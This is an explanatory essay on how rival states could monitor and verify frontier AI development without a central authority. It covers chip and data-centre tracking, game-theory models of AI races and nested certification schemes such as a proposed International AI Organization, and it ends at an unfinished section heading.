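# International monitoring of frontier AI development alongside market competition

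## What there is to observe in frontier AI development, and who is competing

Frontier AI development is the work of building the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies do this work, most of them in the United States and China. They compete for customers, researchers and prestige, while their governments compete for economic and military advantage. In international monitoring, other governments, rival companies or outside inspectors collect information about this work, whether or not any rule applies to it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, written by a group of independent scientists, warns that major powers increasingly treat frontier AI as a national security priority, which raises the risk of an arms race. It argues that trusted ways of checking claims about the technology could lower the tension.

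### How a frontier model is made, and what an outsider can see

Developers build a model from data (the text and other material it learns from), algorithms (the code that turns data into a model) and compute (the specialised chips that run the calculations). Anyone who holds the data and algorithms can copy and hide them, because they are files. Chips are physical objects, so outsiders can detect and count them and suppliers can withhold them, and few firms own many. For these reasons, the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers compute one of the most promising places to check what a developer is doing. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

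Chips leave a commercial trail of sales reports and customs entries. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles public data on the industry, works from that trail, and mismatches in it can be revealing. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI, in *Geopolitics of AI*, considers the pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Its estimate for all chip smuggling into China through 2025 is very wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million, because each performs about 2.3 times as many operations.)

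The data centres that house the chips need substations, backup power and large cooling plants, all of which are visible in satellite images. At Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI, a private research group, judged one building operational because the structure was complete and some of the cooling-tower fans showed the coloured smear that moving blades leave in an image. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment and a cost of $6.4 billion, based on such images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and information about chip supply. The group made these estimates without visiting the site.

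The training run is much harder to follow. It starts with pre-training, the expensive stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens (fragments of words). Cheaper stages follow, such as fine-tuning, which refines the model's behaviour. An outsider who knows the number of chips can calculate an upper limit on the computation they perform in a given period. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so 81,000 of them at full speed for 90 days could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations, or FLOP. The real total would be lower, and the limit doesn't show what the chips were doing, because the same hardware trains models and answers customers' questions. Developers can also spread one run over several sites. Even good data on hardware use does not reliably reveal the type of work, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*,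 a study by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

Public statements do not fill the gap well. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, Huawei announced that its Ascend chips would support the model, and Reuters later reported that Ascend chips had done some of the training. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei did not specify which stage of training. The stage matters for judging whether China can build a frontier model on its own chips, because pre-training is the costly part.

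Next the developer tests the model for ability and dangerous behaviour. This produces test results and internal reports, which stay inside the company unless it chooses to share them. They are also limited as evidence because, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes, even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models.

A company may then use the model internally before giving anyone else access, or without ever selling it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said that their models already speed up their own research, as The Decoder reported in *China is falling behind in the AI race*. This stage is probably the hardest to observe, because no product appears and, from outside the building, a chip used to develop the next model looks the same as one serving a paying customer. The available evidence is in company records and in what employees know, which is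 one reason the UN scientists list whistleblower protection among their four routes to verification.

Once a model is released, outsiders can run their own tests. Some developers also publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. DeepSeek described V4 Pro as roughly level with the American models Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it and placed it closer to the older GPT-5, according to The Decoder, which cautioned that CAISI probably has its own political agenda. However, such tests come late, after training and any internal use.

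### The companies and the two countries

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates of the compute each was using at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving customers together:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
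|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for the top two overlap so much that outsiders can't be sure which led. OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over time in electrical power, which rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. The figures date quickly because the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

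OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies, some of which are also competitors. Google supplies Anthropic, and SpaceX now rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. An observer with access to a few cloud companies could therefore learn a good deal about the developers who rent from them. But Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so a count of chips is a poor measure of how much frontier work is under way.

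China has more competitors in frontier AI than the United States and far fewer chips. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American frontier labs with a changing group of dozens in China. The best known are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), Zhipu AI (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen) and ByteDance (Doubao). An arrangement for monitoring Chinese development would have to cover more than one or two firms.

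Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Huawei's Horinger centre has 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The Chinese numbers are less reliable than the American ones. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese data as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would be roughly a third of all Chinese compute.

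How close Chinese models are to American ones depends on the measure. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the performance gap as "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7 per cent in March 2026, as Business Today reported in *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. On another benchmark, LiveBench, Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3 per cent after DeepSeek's September release, down from 9 per cent in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. But CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. In the newest comparison, from late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Estimates of the lag in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat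 as models may fall behind* range from three months to nine.

A difference of a few percentage points near the top of a test can represent months of work. The index changed its method shortly before the November comparison, which widened the gap somewhat. On balance, an American lead of several months looks better supported than parity. But all of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, and nobody outside the companies can say how far apart the unreleased ones are.

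### Monitoring, verification, enforcement and central control

A country is monitoring a rival's AI development when it learns, say from satellite images and chip sales, that the rival is training a very large model. Verification means testing a specific claim well enough to rely on the answer while distrusting the source. For example, the rival might declare that the training run will use no more than 10^26 FLOP. The ceiling of 6 × 10^26 in the earlier calculation would not settle whether that claim is true, since runs both within and above the declared limit would fit under it.

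Enforcement is the rival's ability to make the first country stop or to penalize it for continuing. The rival can impose sanctions or abandon its own side of a bargain, and neither requires an authority above both countries. Central control does require one, a single body with authority to permit, stop or direct AI development in several countries. A state may have any of the weaker powers without the stronger. It may know of a run but be unable to check its size, or know the exact size but have no means of stopping it. The literature uses these terms more loosely. Harack and colleagues, for instance, count monitoring and reporting as forms of verification, though they treat enforcement as separate and hold that agreements need both verification and enforcement.

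The prover is the party that has to show its compliance, and the verifier is the party that checks. In a mutual agreement, each side plays both roles. A prover can easily show that something exists by producing it. Showing that no secret data centre or undeclared team exists is far harder, and the verifier may need a great deal of evidence to be convinced.

States can do some checking without the prover's help by using national technical means, which are their own tools for watching others, such as satellites and signals intelligence. These work well for observing the broad features of an AI programme, including investment in chips and power. Harack and colleagues conclude that these tools alone cannot establish whether a rival is obeying rules about its computations, because even successful spying is unlikely to give steady access to everything that runs in another country's data centres.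 Checking compliance with such rules therefore requires the prover's cooperation.

Cooperation creates a transparency-security trade-off, because the openness needed to show compliance can expose military or commercial secrets. An inspector who confirms that chips are where their owner declared them to be also learns their location, which an army that depends on them will not want an adversary to know. Similar fears were part of why Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors, who he thought might learn things about his security apparatus that would help foreign powers attack his regime. According to Harack and colleagues, the trade-off is worst when the information is very sensitive and the method of checking reveals more than is needed to verify the claim. It shrinks when the verifier's intelligence services already know what an inspection would reveal.

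Many proposals try to ease the problem with nested layers of oversight. The company keeps records of its training runs and tests. Its own government, which already has legal power over it and can protect its secrets, inspects those records. A small group of states then checks that each government is doing this properly, and the wider world receives only the conclusions. Each layer passes on no more than the next one needs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes one way to get information to the inner layers, in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would verify the notice before granting access to the chips. Countries in the outermost layer also have a stake in the result. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that countries without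 frontier models must either depend on American or Chinese systems or fall behind.

### Which competition would continue

Monitoring alone would leave most of the rivalry unchanged. Companies would still compete on products and price. In September 2026, DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. American and Chinese companies would also still do business with each other, as Amazon does by offering Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to its cloud customers. The two countries would continue to compete in research and for national standing. American developers produced 50 major models in 2025 and Chinese developers produced 30, while China received about 74 per cent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, according to Stanford figures reported in Business Today.

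Some proposals go further and would limit the pace of the most dangerous work by capping the size of training runs, forbidding certain data or training methods, or requiring a model to pass safety tests before anyone uses it. These limits would directly affect the competition, and they face clear political resistance. After Kimi K3 topped a coding leaderboard in the summer of 2026, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, as NDTV reported in *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. His objection is strongest against a limit that applies only to American companies. Harack and colleagues observe that states often refuse to bind themselves unless their rivals do the same, and a government has little reason to rely on a rival's promise if it cannot detect when the rival breaks it.

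## The argument that shared observation can restrain a race without central control

Governments enforce rules on companies through regulators and courts. No such authority stands above the United States and China, so an agreement between them to develop AI carefully would last only while each preferred keeping it to breaking it. The case for monitoring is that observation by itself could produce that preference. It depends on four claims:

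- Rivals cut corners on safety partly because they cannot see what the others are doing.
- Each would take more care if the others did.
- Observation would reveal a breach early enough to matter.
- The side that saw the breach could respond, and would.

The argument needs all four conditions to hold. For example, even a perfect view of a rival's laboratories does not help a government that will not act on what it sees.

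### A game with and without observation

Suppose two countries each choose between developing AI carefully and rushing. The table gives the payoff to the country whose choices are listed on the left. The numbers are invented to show the reasoning.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Be careful** | 3 | 0 |
| **Rush** | 4 | 1 |

If neither country can see the other, each does better by rushing, whether its rival takes care (4 rather than 3) or rushes (1 rather than 0). Both therefore rush and get 1, although each would get 3 if both took care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives the same dilemma by assuming that states care about relative capability. It defines a state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that slows down alone to improve safety becomes less secure.

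If the countries watch each other and one rushes, the other notices in time with probability p and rushes too, which cuts the first country's payoff from 4 to 1. On average, rushing is then worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. Care is worth 3, so care is the better choice when p is above 1/3. The monitoring can therefore be fairly poor and still work, even if it misses six breaches in ten. The threat to rush in response is also believable, because a country facing a rival that rushes gets 1 by rushing and 0 by staying careful.

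False alarms make the test harder to pass. If they push two careful countries into rushing at a rate q, the payoff from care falls to 3 − 2q, and p must exceed (1 + 2q)/3. At q = 0.25, the threshold is 1/2. A system that raises the alarm equally often whether or not the rival is cheating can never meet the threshold.

A bigger prize also raises the threshold for p. If the payoff from rushing alone is 10 instead of 4, and there are no false alarms, p must be above 7/9. Anyone who expects the first country with a certain kind of AI to dominate the other should therefore demand much better monitoring than someone who expects an ordinary commercial lead. Even with monitoring, the countries can still both rush, because if each expects the other to rush, rushing is its best reply unless detection is certain. Each has to come to expect the other to be careful, and monitoring helps sustain that expectation.

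*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) solves a fuller game with the same ordering of payoffs, covering one round of decisions at a public review date. The leading country proposes a level of monitoring, and the other accepts or refuses. In the table, each country gains 3 − 1 = 2 from cooperation, so a country that expected to lose more than that from inspections, through exposed secrets or lost time, would do better to refuse them even if they worked perfectly.

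Some researchers deny that the AI race has these payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the prisoner's dilemma view to people who favour racing to AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). It argues that they overestimate the prize and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), much depends on the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner gains nothing over the loser, each side cares only about avoiding catastrophe, and racing can only make catastrophe more likely. Countries in that position would need little monitoring. Monitoring matters most when the prize is large enough to tempt countries to race but small enough that the risk of detection would deter them.

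### Whether rivals rush because they cannot see each other

Brundage's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) offers direct evidence that competition puts pressure on safety. He observes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy saying that it might relax its safeguards if others did. Outside testers had between a few days and a few weeks with a model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes had many months. Brundage attributes this change partly to more mature testing and partly to competition. However, these companies could see one another's products. Their policies better support the claim that how careful each company is depends on how careful the others are than the claim that companies rush because they don't know what their rivals are doing.

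*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives two historical examples in which poor information increased fear of a rival. Einstein, who had urged the American government to develop an atomic bomb, later said that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build one. In 1957, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. The United States built its own quickly, and by 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

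But better information did not end the rush in either case. According to a note in the same paper, the Manhattan Project went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose, and the United States had more than 1,000 of the missiles by 1965. By then each programme had its own budgets and purposes. Monitoring probably does more good before a race gains such momentum.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the most favourable case. If reliable monitoring shows that a rival will be unable to deploy AGI for a long time, the leader no longer has to fear that the rival will deploy it first and can spend that time on safety. This requires a wide gap, and the American lead over China may be too small.

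*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence on whether people reciprocate caution. The experiment put 338 participants into pairs and had them choose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. Unsafe moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and paid more in each round, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers wrongly predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum rose from 60 to 90 per cent, and that cautious people would choose Unsafe less often.

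The researchers then looked for other patterns. After an opponent chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same in the next round were about 1.8 times as high in their fullest analysis. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose Unsafe, though the statistical support for this was weaker. The researchers found these patterns only after their registered predictions had failed, so the test needs to be repeated. The setback in the experiment also hurt only one player, whereas an AI disaster could harm both countries. Still, players could respond to what their opponents had just done, and they often chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent. Seeing a rival's choice tended to make players copy it, whether it was safe or unsafe, rather than make them more careful.

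Both sides also have to agree on what counts as careful development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even developers who are trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. One country may consider six weeks of testing diligent while the other considers it a breach. An agreement can reduce this problem by limiting what observers can measure, such as the size of a training run, but this leaves some dangerous work outside the limits.

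It is uncertain whether good verification would lead leaders to change course. About 40 researchers and representatives of companies and think tanks discussed this at a workshop in Berkeley and reached no consensus, according to nacicankaya in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. Those who expected a change noted that people who know racing is reckless usually defend it by pointing to what rivals might be doing, and that verification would counter that defence. The doubters thought governments currently judge the rewards of acceleration worth the risks, and that the mere possibility of verification would not change that judgement.

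### Seeing a breach in time

In the game, p is the probability that a country notices a breach in time to respond. The response must come within the breakout time, which is how long a cheater needs to gain a lead that the other country can no longer undo. Some of that time passes before the observer detects the breach (the detection lag), and more passes while it confirms the evidence, debates it and acts (the decision time). Unless the detection lag and decision time together are shorter than the breakout time, the response comes too late and the cheater keeps its payoff of 4, even if detection was certain. Nuclear inspectors set their deadlines by similar reasoning.

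Suppose a forbidden training run takes 90 days and would be decisive once complete. Inspectors read the data centre's records every 30 days, and their government takes 45 days to confirm a finding and act. In the worst case, the government acts on day 75, 15 days before the run ends. If the cheater uses 50% more chips, the run takes about 60 days and the same response comes 15 days too late. Because computing power grows quickly, an inspection timetable that is adequate one year may be too slow the next.

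The kind of response also matters. A country that responds on day 75 by starting its own 90-day run will finish 75 days after the cheater, which helps only if a 75-day lead is not decisive. A response that stops the cheater's run can work at any time before that run ends.

A slow response deters less, even if it comes before breakout, because the cheater gains in the meantime. *Agreements Have a Clock* acknowledges that its own threshold for adequate monitoring would rise for this reason. In the example, if a discovered cheater gets 4 for the half of the period before its rival reacts and 1 for the other half, it averages 2.5 instead of 1. Care is then the better choice only if p is above 2/3, twice the original threshold.

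Governments have sometimes been slow to detect secret weapons programmes. The Soviet Union developed biological weapons in secret while it belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the world learned of the programme from defectors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) attributes the failure to the treaty's reliance on self-reporting and its lack of verification. The case is therefore poor evidence against inspection, but it shows that other countries can miss a large programme when they have no right to look. South Africa's nuclear programme is a more awkward case because foreign governments suspected it early enough but, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, did not realise how far the work had gone. The United States became suspicious because South Africa refused inspections of its reactors, and stopped exporting nuclear fuel to it. South Africa nevertheless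 assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990.

### When more information makes a race more dangerous

The strongest objection is that knowing a rival's strength may cause the corner-cutting that monitoring is supposed to prevent. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how in a simple model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability, drawn uniformly between 0 and some maximum, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

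A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. Here e is enmity, which ranges from 0 (the team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

When two teams each know only their own capability, a team's safety level is its capability divided by e + 1, up to a maximum of 1. Stronger teams therefore take more care, and a reckless team wins only when both are weak. If capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is instead its lead over the runner-up divided by e. Even a strong leader then has to take risks if its rival is close behind, since the rival could otherwise overtake it by cutting its own precautions. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader accepts an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

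The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capability from 0 to 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Enmity 0.5, capability from 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In both rows, the race is safest when teams know no one's capabilities, including their own. Compared with each team knowing only its own capabilities, publishing everyone's nearly triples the danger in the first row, where the teams are bitter rivals and capability counts for more than risk-taking, but makes the race somewhat safer in the second. So once teams know their own capabilities, as companies and governments generally do to some extent, the usual reading of the model, that more information about rivals increases danger, is true only under certain conditions.

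Emery-Xu and colleagues removed one of the model's strongest assumptions, that the higher score always wins. In their version luck also matters, and a quantity called decisiveness determines whether a small lead in performance barely improves a country's chances or almost guarantees victory. They solved the model for two hostile states (enmity 0.9) whose capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, and found that public information is more dangerous than private information when decisiveness is above 6, the level at which a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time. Below that level public information is safer, because countries that learn they are far apart compete less and those that are close together have less to gain from cutting corners.

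They illustrate the four combinations of gap and information with historical races:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear programme | High risk: the missile race of the 1950s |
| **Public information** | High risk: the space race after Sputnik | Low risk: states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, and one case in each cell cannot test it. The cases still raise a concern about AI, because the American and Chinese developers are fairly close together. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as research nears its goal, as the race for the atomic bomb did once physicists knew roughly how much uranium they needed. If leaders come to believe that the first country to automate AI research will gain a permanent lead,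 a published ranking of who is ahead could be dangerous just when demand for it is greatest. In the model, the danger also rises when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. That probably describes AI better, since a system that comes second can still cause a disaster.

In both models, however, each team chooses its safety level once, with no agreement to keep and no later chance to respond to a breach, so deterrence cannot arise. The teams also see one another's capability, whereas the four claims are about seeing whether a rival is doing what it promised. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could move teams away from the dangerous outcome, and they warn that secrecy hinders the trust that agreements need.

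The objection therefore applies mainly to monitoring that reveals who is ahead. Monitoring that confirmed compliance and revealed little else would avoid much of the danger, which is a reason for inspectors to report conclusions instead of raw data. But checking compliance will always reveal something about a rival's position. An inspector who counts a rival's chips and training runs learns a good deal about its strength, and a government told only that there was no breach each month may still work out that its rival is close.

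### The case for moving faster

In work with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger lies in the long period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how capable their rivals are or what they would tolerate. A state that is this uncertain assumes the worst about any new capability, builds up in response and may decide that it is safer to strike early. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, faster and more visible development would shorten the dangerous period. She also expects AGI itself to help by simulating how a crisis might unfold and giving both sides a shared estimate of the consequences.

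Kreps's case depends on governments and competing companies being able to see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress. She admits that a country that opens up while its rival stays closed could suffer for it. Most of the benefit seems to come from this transparency and little from the speed. Speed also makes the timing problem worse. If development goes twice as fast and breakout time halves, inspectors and governments have to work twice as fast too. Brundage, in the same volume, regards the pace as the cause of corner-cutting. Kreps gives a good reason to tell rivals more about a programme that will move quickly anyway, but only a weak reason to speed it up.

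### Responding to a breach when nobody is in charge

The simplest response to a rival that rushes is to match its pace. A country can do this without anyone's permission, and in the game it is enough to make cheating unprofitable. But it works by restarting the race, so both countries face the risks the agreement was meant to avoid.

A country can instead suspend cooperation that its rival values. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the lagging country agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact is self-enforcing because the leader stops sharing if the lagging country cheats, and the lagging country no longer holds back if the leader stops sharing. However, when the rewards for technological leadership are high, the pact can prevent a race only for certain sizes of the gap between the two countries.

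Trade measures, such as refusing to sell chips or the machines that make them, put pressure on a cheater without threatening anyone's life. But they work slowly, because chips already in a data centre keep working and a country can finish its 90-day run long before the shortage affects it. Trade measures also become weaker the more they are used. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so it has less left to withhold.

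Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rely on a harsher response. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems about to give its owner dominance or escape its owner's control. Because every major power would know this, none would attempt such a project. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and believe it already describes the position of the leading powers. Their ladder of escalation begins with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on data centres and power stations come next, then missile strikes and wider hostilities. They doubt that a state could protect a project by building underground, which would take three to five times as long, cost several hundred billion dollars and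 still leave the project open to hackers and disloyal staff.

MAIM requires no central authority, but states must be able to observe each other's AI projects closely. In nuclear deterrence, a visible attack triggers retaliation. Under MAIM, a state has to judge whether an unfinished project is about to become dangerous, even though the same data centre may also be serving ordinary customers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that the standoff would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had enough ability to sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept the need for visibility and argue that the threat of sabotage helps to provide it, because it gives states a reason to admit inspectors and show that their data centres are harmless.

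Suppose that sabotage leaves its target in the game with −5. Rushing is then worth 4 − 9p, and care is the better choice whenever p is above 1/9, so even poor monitoring deters rushing. But observers sometimes make mistakes, and if a careful country is wrongly sabotaged a quarter of the time, its average payoff falls from 3 to 1, the same as in an open race. The threat would still deter cheating, but the agreement would no longer be worth having. Covert sabotage is easy to disguise because training runs often fail on their own, but a developer that blames a software fault will learn nothing about its rival's resolve and will probably try again.

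States may also see a breach and do nothing. If a country responds to only half of the breaches it detects, p must be above 2/3 in the original game. If it responds to fewer than a third, even perfect monitoring fails. Governments have often held back. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, but it judged the available responses to be worse than the threat and let China test its bomb.

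The same thing could happen with AI, especially if leaders take the risk of disaster seriously. If the payoff for mutual rushing in the table were −1 instead of 1, a country that saw its rival rush would do better to stay careful and accept 0 than to rush too. Its threat to match would no longer be believable, and the rival could rush openly and still get 4. As a government's fear of an uncontrolled race grows, it becomes less able to deter one by threatening to join, and it must rely more on responses that hurt the cheater without adding to the danger. Withholding technology is one such response, but it is among the slowest to take effect, so the observer would need to detect the breach even earlier.

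## Nested arrangements: who observes whom at each layer

The layers of oversight described earlier run from the company outwards through its own state and a group of states to the wider world. An arrangement of this kind is nested if it meets three conditions:

- Each layer outside the company checks the layer inside it. The group of states, for example, checks whether each member's regulator is doing its job.
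- Each layer passes on only what the next one needs for its own check.
- Only a company's own state can give it orders. The outer layers can put pressure on that state but cannot command the company.

Proposals differ in the details. The table gives a typical version.

| Layer | What it sees | What it passes on | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company** | Its own code, data, training runs, tests and accidents | Notices of large training runs, risk assessments, test results and incident reports | Delay or change its own models |
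| **State** | The company's reports, records and data centres | Evidence that its rules meet the shared standard and that it enforces them | License, inspect, fine or stop companies on its territory |
| **Group of states** | Each member's laws, the work of its regulator, and sales of chips | A verdict on each member and general findings about risk | Certify a member or withdraw its certificate, after which the others may restrict trade |
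| **Wider world** | The verdicts and general findings | Its own research, complaints and applications to join | Change its own laws and purchases |

Under central control, a single world regulator would directly license and inspect companies in every country, and its staff would hold the secrets of all the competing developers. In a nested arrangement, only inspectors from a company's home state need to see its secrets.

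In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024), Klein and Patrick expect a looser arrangement called a regime complex, in which overlapping bodies each handle part of a problem, such as technical standards or scientific advice, and none is in charge of the rest. A regime complex is easy to build because nobody has to agree on the whole. But if no body has the job of checking another, they can all do their own jobs and still miss a dangerous training run.

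A club of states may use a nested arrangement internally, with members checking one another's regulators. It is a club because it can refuse a rival whatever the rival does, whereas any state that meets the standard can join an open arrangement.

Nesting protects secrets, but information can be lost at every layer. Suppose that a company's records reveal a breach, its regulator finds and reports what is in the records, and the group of states recognises the problem, each with probability 0.9. The chance that all three happen is about 0.73. In the game in the previous section, that is well above the 1/3 needed to deter cheating for an ordinary prize but below the 7/9 (0.78) needed for a very large one. If evidence from outside the chain, such as satellite images and chip sales, would independently reveal three breaches in ten, the overall chance of detection rises to 0.81, which is enough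 in both cases.

Each layer also adds delay. In the earlier example of a 90-day training run, the response came on day 75. If a national regulator first spent 20 days on each finding, the response would come on day 95, after the run had ended. A nested arrangement therefore needs firm deadlines for passing information on.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, worked out a nested design for commercial AI. They left out systems that a state builds under its own authority for military or intelligence purposes, because they expected agreement on those to come more slowly. At the centre of the design is an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would certify countries and leave the companies to national regulators. It would work as follows:

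1. Countries with advanced AI industries set up regulators and help other countries to do the same.
2. A group of these countries founds the IAIO, which writes minimum standards together with the regulators.
3. The IAIO examines whether each country has put the standards into law and can reliably enforce them.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified countries. They may also refuse to sell chips and other inputs to those countries.

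In Trager and colleagues' version, the standards require three kinds of licence. Anyone training a model with more than about 10^24 FLOP would need one, and would have to tell the regulator beforehand about the data, training method and hardware. The company itself would need a second, which would depend on its security and its record of compliance. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third, and would have to account for every chip they bought and turn away unlicensed developers. The data-centre licence would make a secret training run harder, because a developer that rents its chips would need the cloud company's help to hide the run.

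A threshold of 10^24 FLOP is now far too low to single out frontier models. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, already took about twenty times as much compute. The proposal allows the threshold to change, and a real standard would need regular revision.

Trager and colleagues borrowed the structure from three existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries oversee their airlines but leaves governments to ground aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration also assesses other countries itself and can bar the airlines of a country that falls short, and China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet the international standard. The International Maritime Organization audits countries in a similar way for shipping. The Financial Action Task Force, which combats money laundering, also judges whether a country's laws work in practice. It measures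 11 outcomes and puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list.

The comparison with aviation is weakest on rivalry between states. The major powers all want foreign aircraft to be safe, and an audit of an airline regulator reveals little of military value. Trager and colleagues accept that governments' interests diverge more over AI and that some would see monitoring as a chance to learn about a rival's best companies. This is their main reason for leaving inspections to national authorities. The IAIO's staff could still learn secrets while writing standards, since good rules for testing a model may require knowledge of how developers build it.

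Enforcement usually suffers because each government hopes another will bear the cost of punishing a violator. The design can avoid this by making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Every member's law would then already block trade with an uncertified country, and a government that wanted to spare a violator would have to change its own law. Trager and colleagues admit that this stronger version would be harder to start. It would also be fragile if a country with a large market left, because the remaining members might drop the requirement rather than lose the trade.

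Small countries may be unable to afford a regulator that understands frontier AI. If such a country asked, the IAIO could monitor its companies while the country kept the power to punish them. Small countries also have reason to want a place in the arrangement because, as Kumari (2026) points out in *AI slow down*, states outside the contest between the United States and China could lose influence over the rules if the two powers treat AI mainly as a race.

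### An inspection agency backed by control of chips

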